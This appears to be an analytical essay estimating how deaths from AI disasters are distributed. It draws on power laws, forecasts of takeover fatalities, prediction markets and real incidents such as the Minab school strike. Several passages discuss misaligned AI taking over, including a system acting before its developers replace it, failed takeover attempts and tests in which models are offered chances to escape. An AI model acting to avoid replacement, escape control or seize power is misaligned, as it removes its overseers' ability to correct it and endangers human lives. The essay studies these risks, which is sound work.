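The chance of a partial disaster depends on how wide a range of AI strength would lead to one. Suppose the AI's strength relative to the people resisting it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of ten doublings. Near the bottom of the range it kills almost no one, and near the top it kills everyone. If the zone between these outcomes is one doubling wide, 10% of conflicts end in partial disaster. If it is five doublings wide, half of them do.

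Fast progress shortens the time AI spends in that zone. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles about every 3.6 months. If AI's strength in a conflict grew at the same pace, it would pass through a zone one doubling wide in less than four months, leaving little time for partial disasters. Scrooge Mcduck gave speed as the reason the curve for AI might be spikier, and this is probably the simplest argument for it. But no one has measured how wide the zone is.

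### How many people a takeover would kill

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in a November 2026 lecture of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He said the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the risk would be much lower in practice, but still thought it exceptionally high. He also said that no quantitative model or reference class supports any such number.

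He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, if people could not keep their environment habitable. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his earlier statement that "most people could die". His warning supports a high probability for a route to disaster that has no historical record, but not the claim that this route kills everyone or no one.

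In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
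| AI actively wants to kill people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

In the industrial expansion scenario, AI builds so much that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, for instance because waste heat boils the oceans. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, because the AI might care a little itself or might trade with others who do. He gives a 20% chance that slight concern would fail, for example because several AI systems were racing each other. The chance that slight concern exists and is enough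 is therefore about 70%.

A commenter on the notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Multiplying by the same 80% gives about a 10% chance that people survive for this reason. The estimate of extinction depends more on this one judgement than on anything about weapons or strategy, and there is no way to settle it from history.

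Greenblatt's figures also limit the local exponent. If 25% of takeovers cause extinction and the others kill 35% of people on average, then between 46% and 100% of takeovers kill at least a tenth of humanity. The local exponent between a tenth of humanity and everyone is therefore between log₁₀(46/25) and log₁₀(100/25), or 0.26 to 0.60. The exponent for wars, 0.53, is inside that range.

The curve is much flatter below a tenth of humanity. Even if every takeover killed at least 1,000 people, the local exponent between 1,000 and 800 million deaths would be at most 0.06. On Greenblatt's estimates, then, takeovers rarely kill only thousands or millions of people, but they often kill hundreds of millions or more without killing everyone. The severity distribution would have a broad hump near the top instead of a narrow spike at extinction.

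Another reply to Greenblatt defends the spike. It gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The local exponent between 1% and 99% is

log₁₀(37 / 29) / log₁₀(99) = 0.05

The reply argues that people would fight back if an AI's activities threatened to kill billions. They would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them, and few conflicts would end with a death toll between these extremes. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to limit harm until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly.

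The reply compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill no one, and about half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive. The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, since passengers share one cabin and one impact. Eight billion people live in many places with different climates, food supplies and governments. An AI would have to reach all of them, or make the whole planet uninhabitable, for their fates to be as closely linked as those of people on one plane.

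Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Because "doom" is ambiguous, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment and extinction as separate endpoints. A takeover that killed no one would be a catastrophe but would count as zero in a distribution of deaths.

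Reading a probability of takeover as a probability of extinction therefore exaggerates the spike. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. If that means roughly what Greenblatt means by a takeover, and a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of extinction is about 4%.

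### What could fill the gap

Waiting is a good strategy only for a system that expects to survive until it is stronger. In the earlier example, the system had a 10% chance of success today and 60% in a year. If its developers are 90% likely to replace it within the year, instead of 50%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. This situation is plausible because AI companies release new models every few months.

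*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that a catastrophe would come without warning now looks weaker. Its reasons include changes to model weights, slower progress towards superintelligence, and jagged capabilities, meaning that a system can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. A jagged system might be good at hacking but bad at judging whether it could win a fight, which would make it likely to attack too soon.

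The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that weaker systems act early. According to the summary that introduces Christiano's lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents didn't aim for a full takeover or treat humans as obstacles to overcome. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano described the harm from this and similar incidents as very small, but added that more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. The incident makes it harder to believe that AI will reveal no dangerous behaviour before it is able to take over, but it adds no data point to a distribution of deaths.

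Failed AI takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely if there are many different rogue systems, because one of them might benefit from a pandemic even if the others don't. He also expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people when they take over, because they would find it harder to secure power without doing so. In the debate about warning shots, one participant gave a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world and a 60% chance of a major incident, such as an AI secretly blowing up a building. For both estimates, the participant assumed that progress is gradual and that developers haven't yet solved the underlying problem.

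People who misuse AI can cause disasters of almost any size, because they differ in skill and aims. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, weapons and cyberattacks were among the risks with the highest expected severity. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" covered economic and social harm as well as deaths, so the result is stronger evidence that AI could cause serious harm in many ways than it is for any particular death toll.

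In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system strikes suddenly, with a slower, accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions interact and make each other worse. The accumulative route could produce many medium-sized disasters before a collapse. Whether this made the curve less spiky would depend on how analysts grouped the deaths, since counting all the disruptions as one event would again concentrate the deaths in a single extreme event.

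None of these routes removes a spike, because their risks are added to the risk from a takeover. In the example with a 3% chance of extinction, the local exponent would return to 0.53 only if AI also posed a further 7% chance of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Ordinary misuse would rarely kill that many people. The best candidates for disasters that large are engineered pandemics, wars between major powers, and takeovers that leave many survivors.

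### Evidence that would favour each side

A failed takeover attempt that killed thousands of people would be strong evidence against the theory that AI waits until it can win. Suppose someone thinks this theory and the theory that weaker systems act early are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of a visible failed attempt over some period is 1% if AI waits and 20% if weaker systems act early. One failed attempt would raise the person's credence in early action from 50% to 95%, but a period without one would raise their credence in waiting only to 55%.

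An absence of smaller AI disasters is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI systems have no harmful aims, that they are hiding them, or that such aims will emerge only in more capable systems. A long absence would be evidence against combining a high estimate of extinction risk with a power law based on historical disasters, but we couldn't tell from it whether the estimate or the power law is wrong.

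Developers can look for evidence without waiting for deaths by giving models opportunities to escape with different chances of success. Attempts made even when the odds are poor would support the expectation of early failures, while holding back until the odds are good would support the case for a spike. The test works only if the models don't realize they are being tested.

Testing many models together would show whether copies and rival models fail on the same inputs. If they do, large simultaneous disasters become more plausible, but if their faults differ, many failures should remain local. Exercises with power grids, hospitals and epidemic controls could show whether damage rises steadily with the strength of an attack or stays low until the defences collapse. A steady rise would mean that attacks across a wide range of strengths would cause partial disasters.

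To judge between Greenblatt and his critics, researchers would need to know whether misaligned models keep some concern for human life. If these models still spare people when that takes little effort, a takeover is more likely to leave survivors. If that concern usually disappears along with the other intended goals, most takeovers would kill nearly everyone.

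## What forecasts and prediction markets imply about severity

Too few AI disasters are on record to fit a curve, but many people have forecast them. Anyone who gives the probabilities of exceeding two different death tolls has in effect chosen a tail exponent, β, for the sizes in between. We can compare those exponents with the ones from wars and epidemics.

### From two probabilities to an exponent

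A forecast usually gives the chance of at least one disaster of a given size before some date. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, it hides how many small disasters the forecaster expects. The first step is therefore to convert each probability p to a rate, the expected number of disasters in the period:

rate = −ln(1 − p)

A probability of 80% becomes 1.61 disasters, 40% becomes 0.51, and 1% stays at almost exactly 0.01. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates for death tolls x₁ and x₂, then

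β = ln(r₁ / r₂) / ln(x₂ / x₁)

β is the local tail exponent, calculated from rates instead of survival probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 80% for at least 100 deaths and 40% for at least 1,000. Converted to rates, these fall by a factor of 3.15, so β is 0.50. Without the conversion, the factor would be 2 and β would be 0.30.

The conversion assumes that disasters happen independently. A forecaster who thinks AI will cause either no disasters or dozens could give an 80% chance of at least one, yet have an expected number far above 1.61. The problem is serious only at high probabilities, so it mostly affects forecasts of small disasters.

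### Deaths or dollars

On Metaculus, a site where people forecast events for points, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers malfunctions that cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. A harder version raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. By November 2025, the median forecast had risen from 75% (135 people) to 80% (141 people) for the first question, and from 25% (36 people) to 40% (41 people) for the harder one. The later figures appear beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* (2023), a question about AI cyberattacks before 2025. Forecasters gave that event a 1% chance, and the question resolved No.

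The newer pair of forecasts gives a β of 0.50 when severity is measured in deaths, and pairing 80% with the older 25% gives 0.75. But a disaster can also qualify by its cost, and the cost threshold rises 200-fold while the death threshold rises only tenfold. The same forecasts give a β of 0.22 to 0.32 when severity is measured in dollars.

Neither range is a clean estimate of β for deaths alone. Many of the smaller disasters that forecasters have in mind probably qualify by cost, and most of those would cost less than $200 billion. Because these drop out at the higher threshold, the rate falls faster between the two questions than it would if only deaths counted, so β for deaths alone may well be below 0.5.

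Other questions combine deaths and money at different exchange rates. One Metaculus threshold treats a death as equal to $10 million, and the other treats it as equal to $200 million. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is more carefully defined and fixes the value of a death at $10 million. In July 2025 its 70 traders put the chance of such an incident by the end of 2030 at 71%.

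The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the lowest exchange rate between deaths and financial losses, at $100,000 per death. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will cause one by 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described this as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but an expert who expected only financial losses could have given the same estimate.

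### Scrooge Mcduck's markets

Scrooge Mcduck's series on Manifold avoids the problem by counting only deaths. Eight markets with the same rules cover disasters before 2040, and their death counts include the best available estimate of any deaths still to come, for example from a poisoned atmosphere. The table gives the prices from April 2025.

| Deaths, at least | Price | Rate | β over the next tenfold step |
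|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 1.51 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 29% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.07 | |

The average β is 0.19, far below the 0.53 that Clauset found for wars. If the curve started at the same 78% but fell as steeply as the war record does, the chance of a billion deaths would be about 0.03% instead of 7%. Traders in these markets, which were designed by an advocate of power laws, have therefore priced in a much flatter curve than any historical record of deaths supports.

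The prices don't match the near-binary forecast either, because their curve is steepest at the last step, where that forecast implies it should be flattest.

I wouldn't read much into individual steps, because only nine people had traded in the market for 10 million deaths. In Scrooge Mcduck's similar series for disasters before 2029, the market for at least 1,000 deaths was at one point priced at 55% and the market for at least 10,000 at 56%. These probabilities can't both be right, since every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have bought the first and sold the second, but few people would tie up play money for years to gain one percentage point. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

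Combining markets with different rules is misleading. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* stood at 73% through the end of 2035, with six traders. Scrooge Mcduck's market for the same number of deaths stood at 60%, although it runs four years longer. The 73% market also covers misuse, and its creator confirmed that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count once they reached 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers.

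Traders in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* market divide their probability among bands of severity. In December 2025, the bands for 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, 10,000 to 100,000, and over 100,000 each stood at 5%. These prices imply a β of 0.25, but the market had only three traders, and the equal prices probably mean that they hadn't thought hard about how the bands' probabilities should differ.

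### Forecasts of extreme disasters

Metaculus also has questions about disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe of that size, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. This is already a question about a single disaster, so the answer needs no conversion to a rate. The second toll is 9.5 times the first, and a 50% chance of reaching it gives

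β = ln(2) / ln(9.5) = 0.31

The median fell from 68%, when 226 people had answered the question, to 45% in March 2025, when 241 had. This raised the corresponding β from 0.17 to 0.35. The forecasters also disagree widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 13% (β = 0.91) to 86% (β = 0.07). Some expect a thinner tail than the record of industrial accidents has, and others hold something close to the near-binary view.

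The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a better comparison because the same people forecast several hazards. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported its results on AI. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

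| Hazard, by 2100 | At least 10% die | Extinction | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (30 AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 0.62 |
| AI (88 superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| Natural causes other than disease (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 1.7 |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.9 |
| Natural pathogens (superforecasters) | 1% | 0.0018% | 2.7 |

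The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But they thought an AI catastrophe had about an 18% chance of going on to cause extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one. Their β for AI looks ordinary beside the war record, yet it is by far the lowest of the hazards they considered. (The two pathogen rows come from a survey after the tournament, so the match there is less exact.)

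By historical standards, 18% is high or low depending on how the curve bends near the top. With the β for wars, the equivalent figure was 30% under a plain power law, which stays straight, and about 7% under Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which bends gradually. The superforecasters' 18% and the experts' 24% fall between the two, so both groups expect a larger share of AI disasters to be extreme than the bending war curve implies, but a smaller share than the straight one implies.

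The exponent also changes with the date. For disasters by 2030, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction, so β is 2.0. It falls to 1.4 for disasters by 2050 and 0.75 for those by 2100. The experts' values for the same dates fall from 1.2 to 0.67 and then 0.62. We would expect this pattern from people who think that early AI could cause a catastrophe but only much more capable AI could cause extinction. If they are right, no single exponent describes the whole century, and faster progress would flatten the curve sooner.

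The forecasts date from October 2022, and AI progress has been faster than many participants expected. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The survey didn't cover the chance of a smaller catastrophe under that assumption, so the effect on β is unknown.

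### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A trader who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if it happens. Betting against extinction is safe, because the bet can only be settled if people survive. Market prices should therefore understate the probability of extinction, however well informed the traders are.

Markets on smaller disasters have a milder form of the same bias. Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* covered disasters with at least 100,000 deaths. One trader suspected that its prices for AI and nuclear war were too low, because the trader thought that either disaster, if it reached that threshold, would quite likely kill billions, possibly including the person who had bet on it.

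This bias affects the exponent as well as the prices. Suppose traders believe there is a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people, a 7% chance that it kills at least a billion, and a 6% chance that it kills everyone. A trader who cares only about winnings ignores the 6%, because money is worthless if everyone dies. The remaining 94% includes a 4% chance of at least a million deaths and a 1% chance of at least a billion, so the prices settle at 4/94 (4.3%) and 1/94 (1.1%). Between those two tolls, β is 0.05 under the traders' beliefs but 0.20 under the prices. The bias therefore makes the tail of AI risk look thinner than traders believe it is, which may help to explain the steep last step in Scrooge Mcduck's series.

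Traders cannot collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a market that cancels all bets before the date it asks about. Traders can profit only by selling to someone else at a higher price, so they are betting on what later traders will believe. At one point this market put the chance that AI wipes out humanity before 2030 at 13%, while an ordinary market on much the same question stood at 5%. Ordinary markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. This is more likely because traders gain little from correcting prices in markets that take decades to settle than because the risk disappears after 2060.

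The persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, rewarding participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can also reward them for knowing their colleagues. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to each other.

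Participants with high scores gave lower forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.82% and the chance of extinction at 0.088%, which gives a β of 1.3. For the top fifth of experts, β was 1.1. Both values are close to the local exponent of 1.1 from the war record once the curve is bent to account for the limited size of the population. These groups had only 16 superforecasters and five experts, so the agreement could easily be luck.

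### Epidemics that AI helps to cause

Estimates of the risk from AI-aided epidemics can take frequency from forecasters and severity from historical records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

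In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Because the forecasters expected this capability far too late, there is reason to doubt that their low estimates of harm from AI are safe upper limits.

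Experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The study covers only one death toll, so it gives no exponent, and an analyst has to take one from another source to estimate the risk of an epidemic with 10 million deaths. With the β of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics, about 6% of epidemics with 100,000 deaths reach 10 million, which reduces the 1.5% annual risk to 0.09%. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, about 60% of respiratory pandemics with roughly 100,000 deaths reach 10 million, which gives 0.9%. This tenfold higher estimate is the better guide to an attack with a contagious respiratory virus, because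 Cirillo and Taleb's historical list also includes many diseases that spread less easily.

### Grilo's extrapolation from small disasters

In an exchange with Michael Dickens, Vasco Grilo said he had fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes. He extended it to the whole population and got a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100.

We can do a rough version of the calculation by taking β from the two malfunction questions' forecasts for 100 and 1,000 deaths and extending the curve to eight billion. We also assume that disasters continue at the same rate until 2100, a period about nine times as long as the one the forecasts cover.

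| Forecasts for 100 and 1,000 deaths | β | Extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.002% |
| 75% and 25% | 0.68 | 0.005% |
| 80% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The second row is close to Grilo's figure. But when the forecast for 1,000 deaths rises from 25% to 40%, as it did by November 2025, the implied risk of extinction rises about ninetyfold. The extrapolation starts from a question that about 40 people answered and extends to a death toll eight million times larger. It also treats β as an exponent for deaths, although many of the disasters behind the forecasts may qualify only by their financial cost. Dickens was right to object that uncertainty about the exponent should by itself raise the estimate. The simple average of the three rows is about 0.06%, 15 times Grilo's figure.

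Grilo thinks even this curve overestimates the risk. That may be true of disasters that result from ordinary malfunctions, but the calculation leaves out the risk of takeover by a misaligned system, which would barely affect forecasts of small disasters.

Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, used the same site's forecasts of extreme disasters to estimate a 2.84% chance of extinction from AI this century, about 700 times his later figure. He calculated from the Metaculus medians that AI had a 7.2% chance of killing more than 95% of people. He then combined his own guesses with those of the researcher Luisa Rodriguez to estimate a roughly 39% chance that the survivors would die out. In October 2025, the median answer from 76 people to a direct question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024),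 was 2%.

The 0.004% is extrapolated from Metaculus forecasters' view of small disasters, so it is not really their view of extinction. The extrapolation assumes that nothing new happens at larger sizes, which people who fear extinction dispute.

### Why medians need not form one curve

Forecasts of small malfunctions and the tournament's forecasts for 2100 give exponents between 0.5 and 0.75, roughly the range for wars. The Manifold series and the Ragnarök question give 0.17 to 0.35, which is flatter than the war record and at or below the lowest estimate for epidemics. No crowd's exponent is close to the 0.007 implied by Dickens's own numbers. But a crowd's exponent may not match that of any individual member, as this invented example shows.

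| Forecaster | At least 10% die | Everyone dies | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Medians | 10% | 0.9% | 1.1 |

Forecaster A expects a spike, forecaster B expects a thin tail, and forecaster C is in between. B gave the median estimate for the smaller disaster and A gave the median for extinction, so the combined β of 1.1 mixes estimates from two people with very different forecasts.

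The medians in this example at least come from the same three people. When different people answer each question, the results can contradict each other. In the forecasts Grilo used in 2022, the chance of losing more than 95% of humanity was 7.2% from AI alone but only 4.16% from any cause.

The results also depend on which average is used. In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Six members gave answers from 1% to 40%, with a geometric mean of about 10% and an arithmetic mean of 17%. On the two malfunction questions, the earlier Metaculus medians give a β of 0.68, while the means (64.1% and 30.5%) give 0.45.

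An analyst who is free to choose which forecasts to combine can get almost any exponent. The expert survey's 21.5% for a million deaths by 2030 and the tournament experts' 0.35% for 800 million deaths by the same year give a β of 0.63, which appears to agree with the historical records, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. One is a mean and the other a median, the two groups answered three years apart, and the survey figure includes financial losses.

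A better survey would ask each forecaster for the whole curve, counting only deaths and using one definition of an AI-caused event. Researchers could then calculate an exponent for each person and average the curves instead of the separate answers. They could also see whether an intermediate exponent reflects agreement or a split between forecasters who expect a spike and those who don't.

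## How to check the curve against AI's record so far

AI's record is a rough check on the curves analysts draw from history and forecasts. By December 2026, AI systems had played a part in many deaths, mostly one or a few at a time. The deadliest event that investigators have linked to modern AI is a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026. How much AI contributed is still in dispute.

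### Deaths on the road, online, in hospitals and in war

Driver-assistance systems have one of the longest records. By April 2024, the US road safety regulator had linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it. A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, and one crash doesn't cause another, so these deaths add up slowly unless a faulty update reaches a whole fleet at once.

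Most deaths that families blame on chatbots are suicides of individual users. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his distress. OpenAI denies that its chatbot contributed.

Chatbots could have contributed to many more suicides than the known cases. More than 700,000 people die by suicide every year, so if one in 1,000 of those deaths would not have happened without a chatbot, that would be about 700 deaths a year. A list of incidents would miss most of them, as well as the people whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide.

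Medical deaths are even harder to attribute, because the patients were already ill. In 2018, Britain's health secretary blamed a computer algorithm for missed invitations to breast screening, and said the error might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 women. The government later lowered the estimate. That algorithm was ordinary scheduling software, but if a diagnostic AI missed a few extra tumours in every thousand scans, researchers could likewise estimate the number of victims but not identify them.

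Military targeting probably accounts for the most deaths. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) describes a documentary in which Israeli intelligence officers testify that they used AI to find and kill people in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations. Russia and Ukraine have also begun using drones that choose their own targets when they lose radio contact with their pilots.

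### The Minab school strike

Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank them, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). UN and Iranian officials first reported at least 168 deaths at Minab, and a UN mission later counted 157.

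The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, a wall separated it from the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the building as a military site when the war began.

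In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame the deaths on the analysts who compiled the target lists. They think an AI system would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. But Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy reliance on AI contributed. According to Hindustan Times' summary of that report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some US staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

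These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and others then trusted software to catch it. The target was old and fixed, so the US might have struck it without AI, but hitting 1,000 targets in a day left little time to check each one. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

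### How the counting rule changes the record

Whether AI has already caused an event with at least 100 deaths depends on the rules for attributing deaths to AI and grouping them into events.

| Rule | Deadliest event that qualifies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own conduct was the main cause | Single crashes and suicides, many of them disputed | A few at most |
| AI contributed to a human decision | Minab school strike | About 157 |
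| Any automated software counts, and deaths from one fault count together | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | 346 |
| A whole AI-assisted air campaign counts as one event | Bombing of Iran or Gaza | Probably over 1,000 |

The Boeing crashes appear because some researchers define AI broadly. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covers algorithmic and automated systems, and it includes a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew. This almost certainly involved the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed the nose down after faulty sensor readings. Few people would call that software AI. Two crashes less than five months apart killed 189 and 157 people. Scrooge Mcduck's rule for grouping deaths would count them as one event because both had the same fault.

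Grouping matters even more in war. If only one in ten of the 13,000 strikes on Iran had killed one person each, the campaign counted as a single event would have 1,300 deaths. An analyst who borrows β = 0.53 from the record of wars should arguably group the strikes, because each entry in that record is a whole war. But the case for attributing the event to AI is then weaker, because AI helped choose the targets but did not start the war.

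Analysts can also divide responsibility, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash and the driver two-thirds. If an analyst thinks AI bears a tenth of the responsibility for Minab, entering it as 16 deaths would be reasonable for adding up AI's total harm. For estimating a tail, it would be better to enter it as an event with 157 deaths and a weight of one-tenth, because the tail describes how large disasters are, and dividing the blame doesn't change how many people died.

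Legislators have written rules of their own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risks". These are risks that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

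- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to model it more closely on California's law.

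The Minab strike was deadly enough to pass either law's threshold, but it probably fails the other conditions because a human apparently approved it. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, although a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Both laws count serious injuries together with deaths, so a list of events that met their thresholds wouldn't be a record of death tolls.

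### Why incident databases can't yet give an exponent

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases with links to news reports, listed almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Those are enough incidents to fit a curve, but they lack a comparable measure of harm. One of the newest, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Of the 346 incidents it recorded for 2025, 179 involved faked voices, images or video, and only 37 involved violent or unsafe content.

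MIT's tracker adds severity ratings to these cases. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. They treat the ratings as ordered categories, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount. The ratings therefore can't be used to estimate β, because its formula uses the ratio of each event's size to the threshold.

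The ratings for direct financial harm show how much this matters. At least 1,176 incidents are rated 1 or more and ten are rated 5, so the count falls by a factor of roughly 120 to 150 over four steps. That drop is equally consistent with a β of about 1.1 if each step means three times as much money, about 0.5 (close to the value for wars) if it means ten times as much, and about 0.26 if it means a hundred times as much.

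Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are, but their result isn't evidence of a heavy tail. Environmental harm has the highest score on their main index, 0.461, because nearly all its ratings are equally low, not because a few disasters account for most of the damage. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity.

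A much larger data set contains a power law, but it describes news coverage rather than deaths. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used language models to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, then fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. That number is a poor proxy for deaths because a celebrity deepfake can easily attract more articles than a fatal crash.

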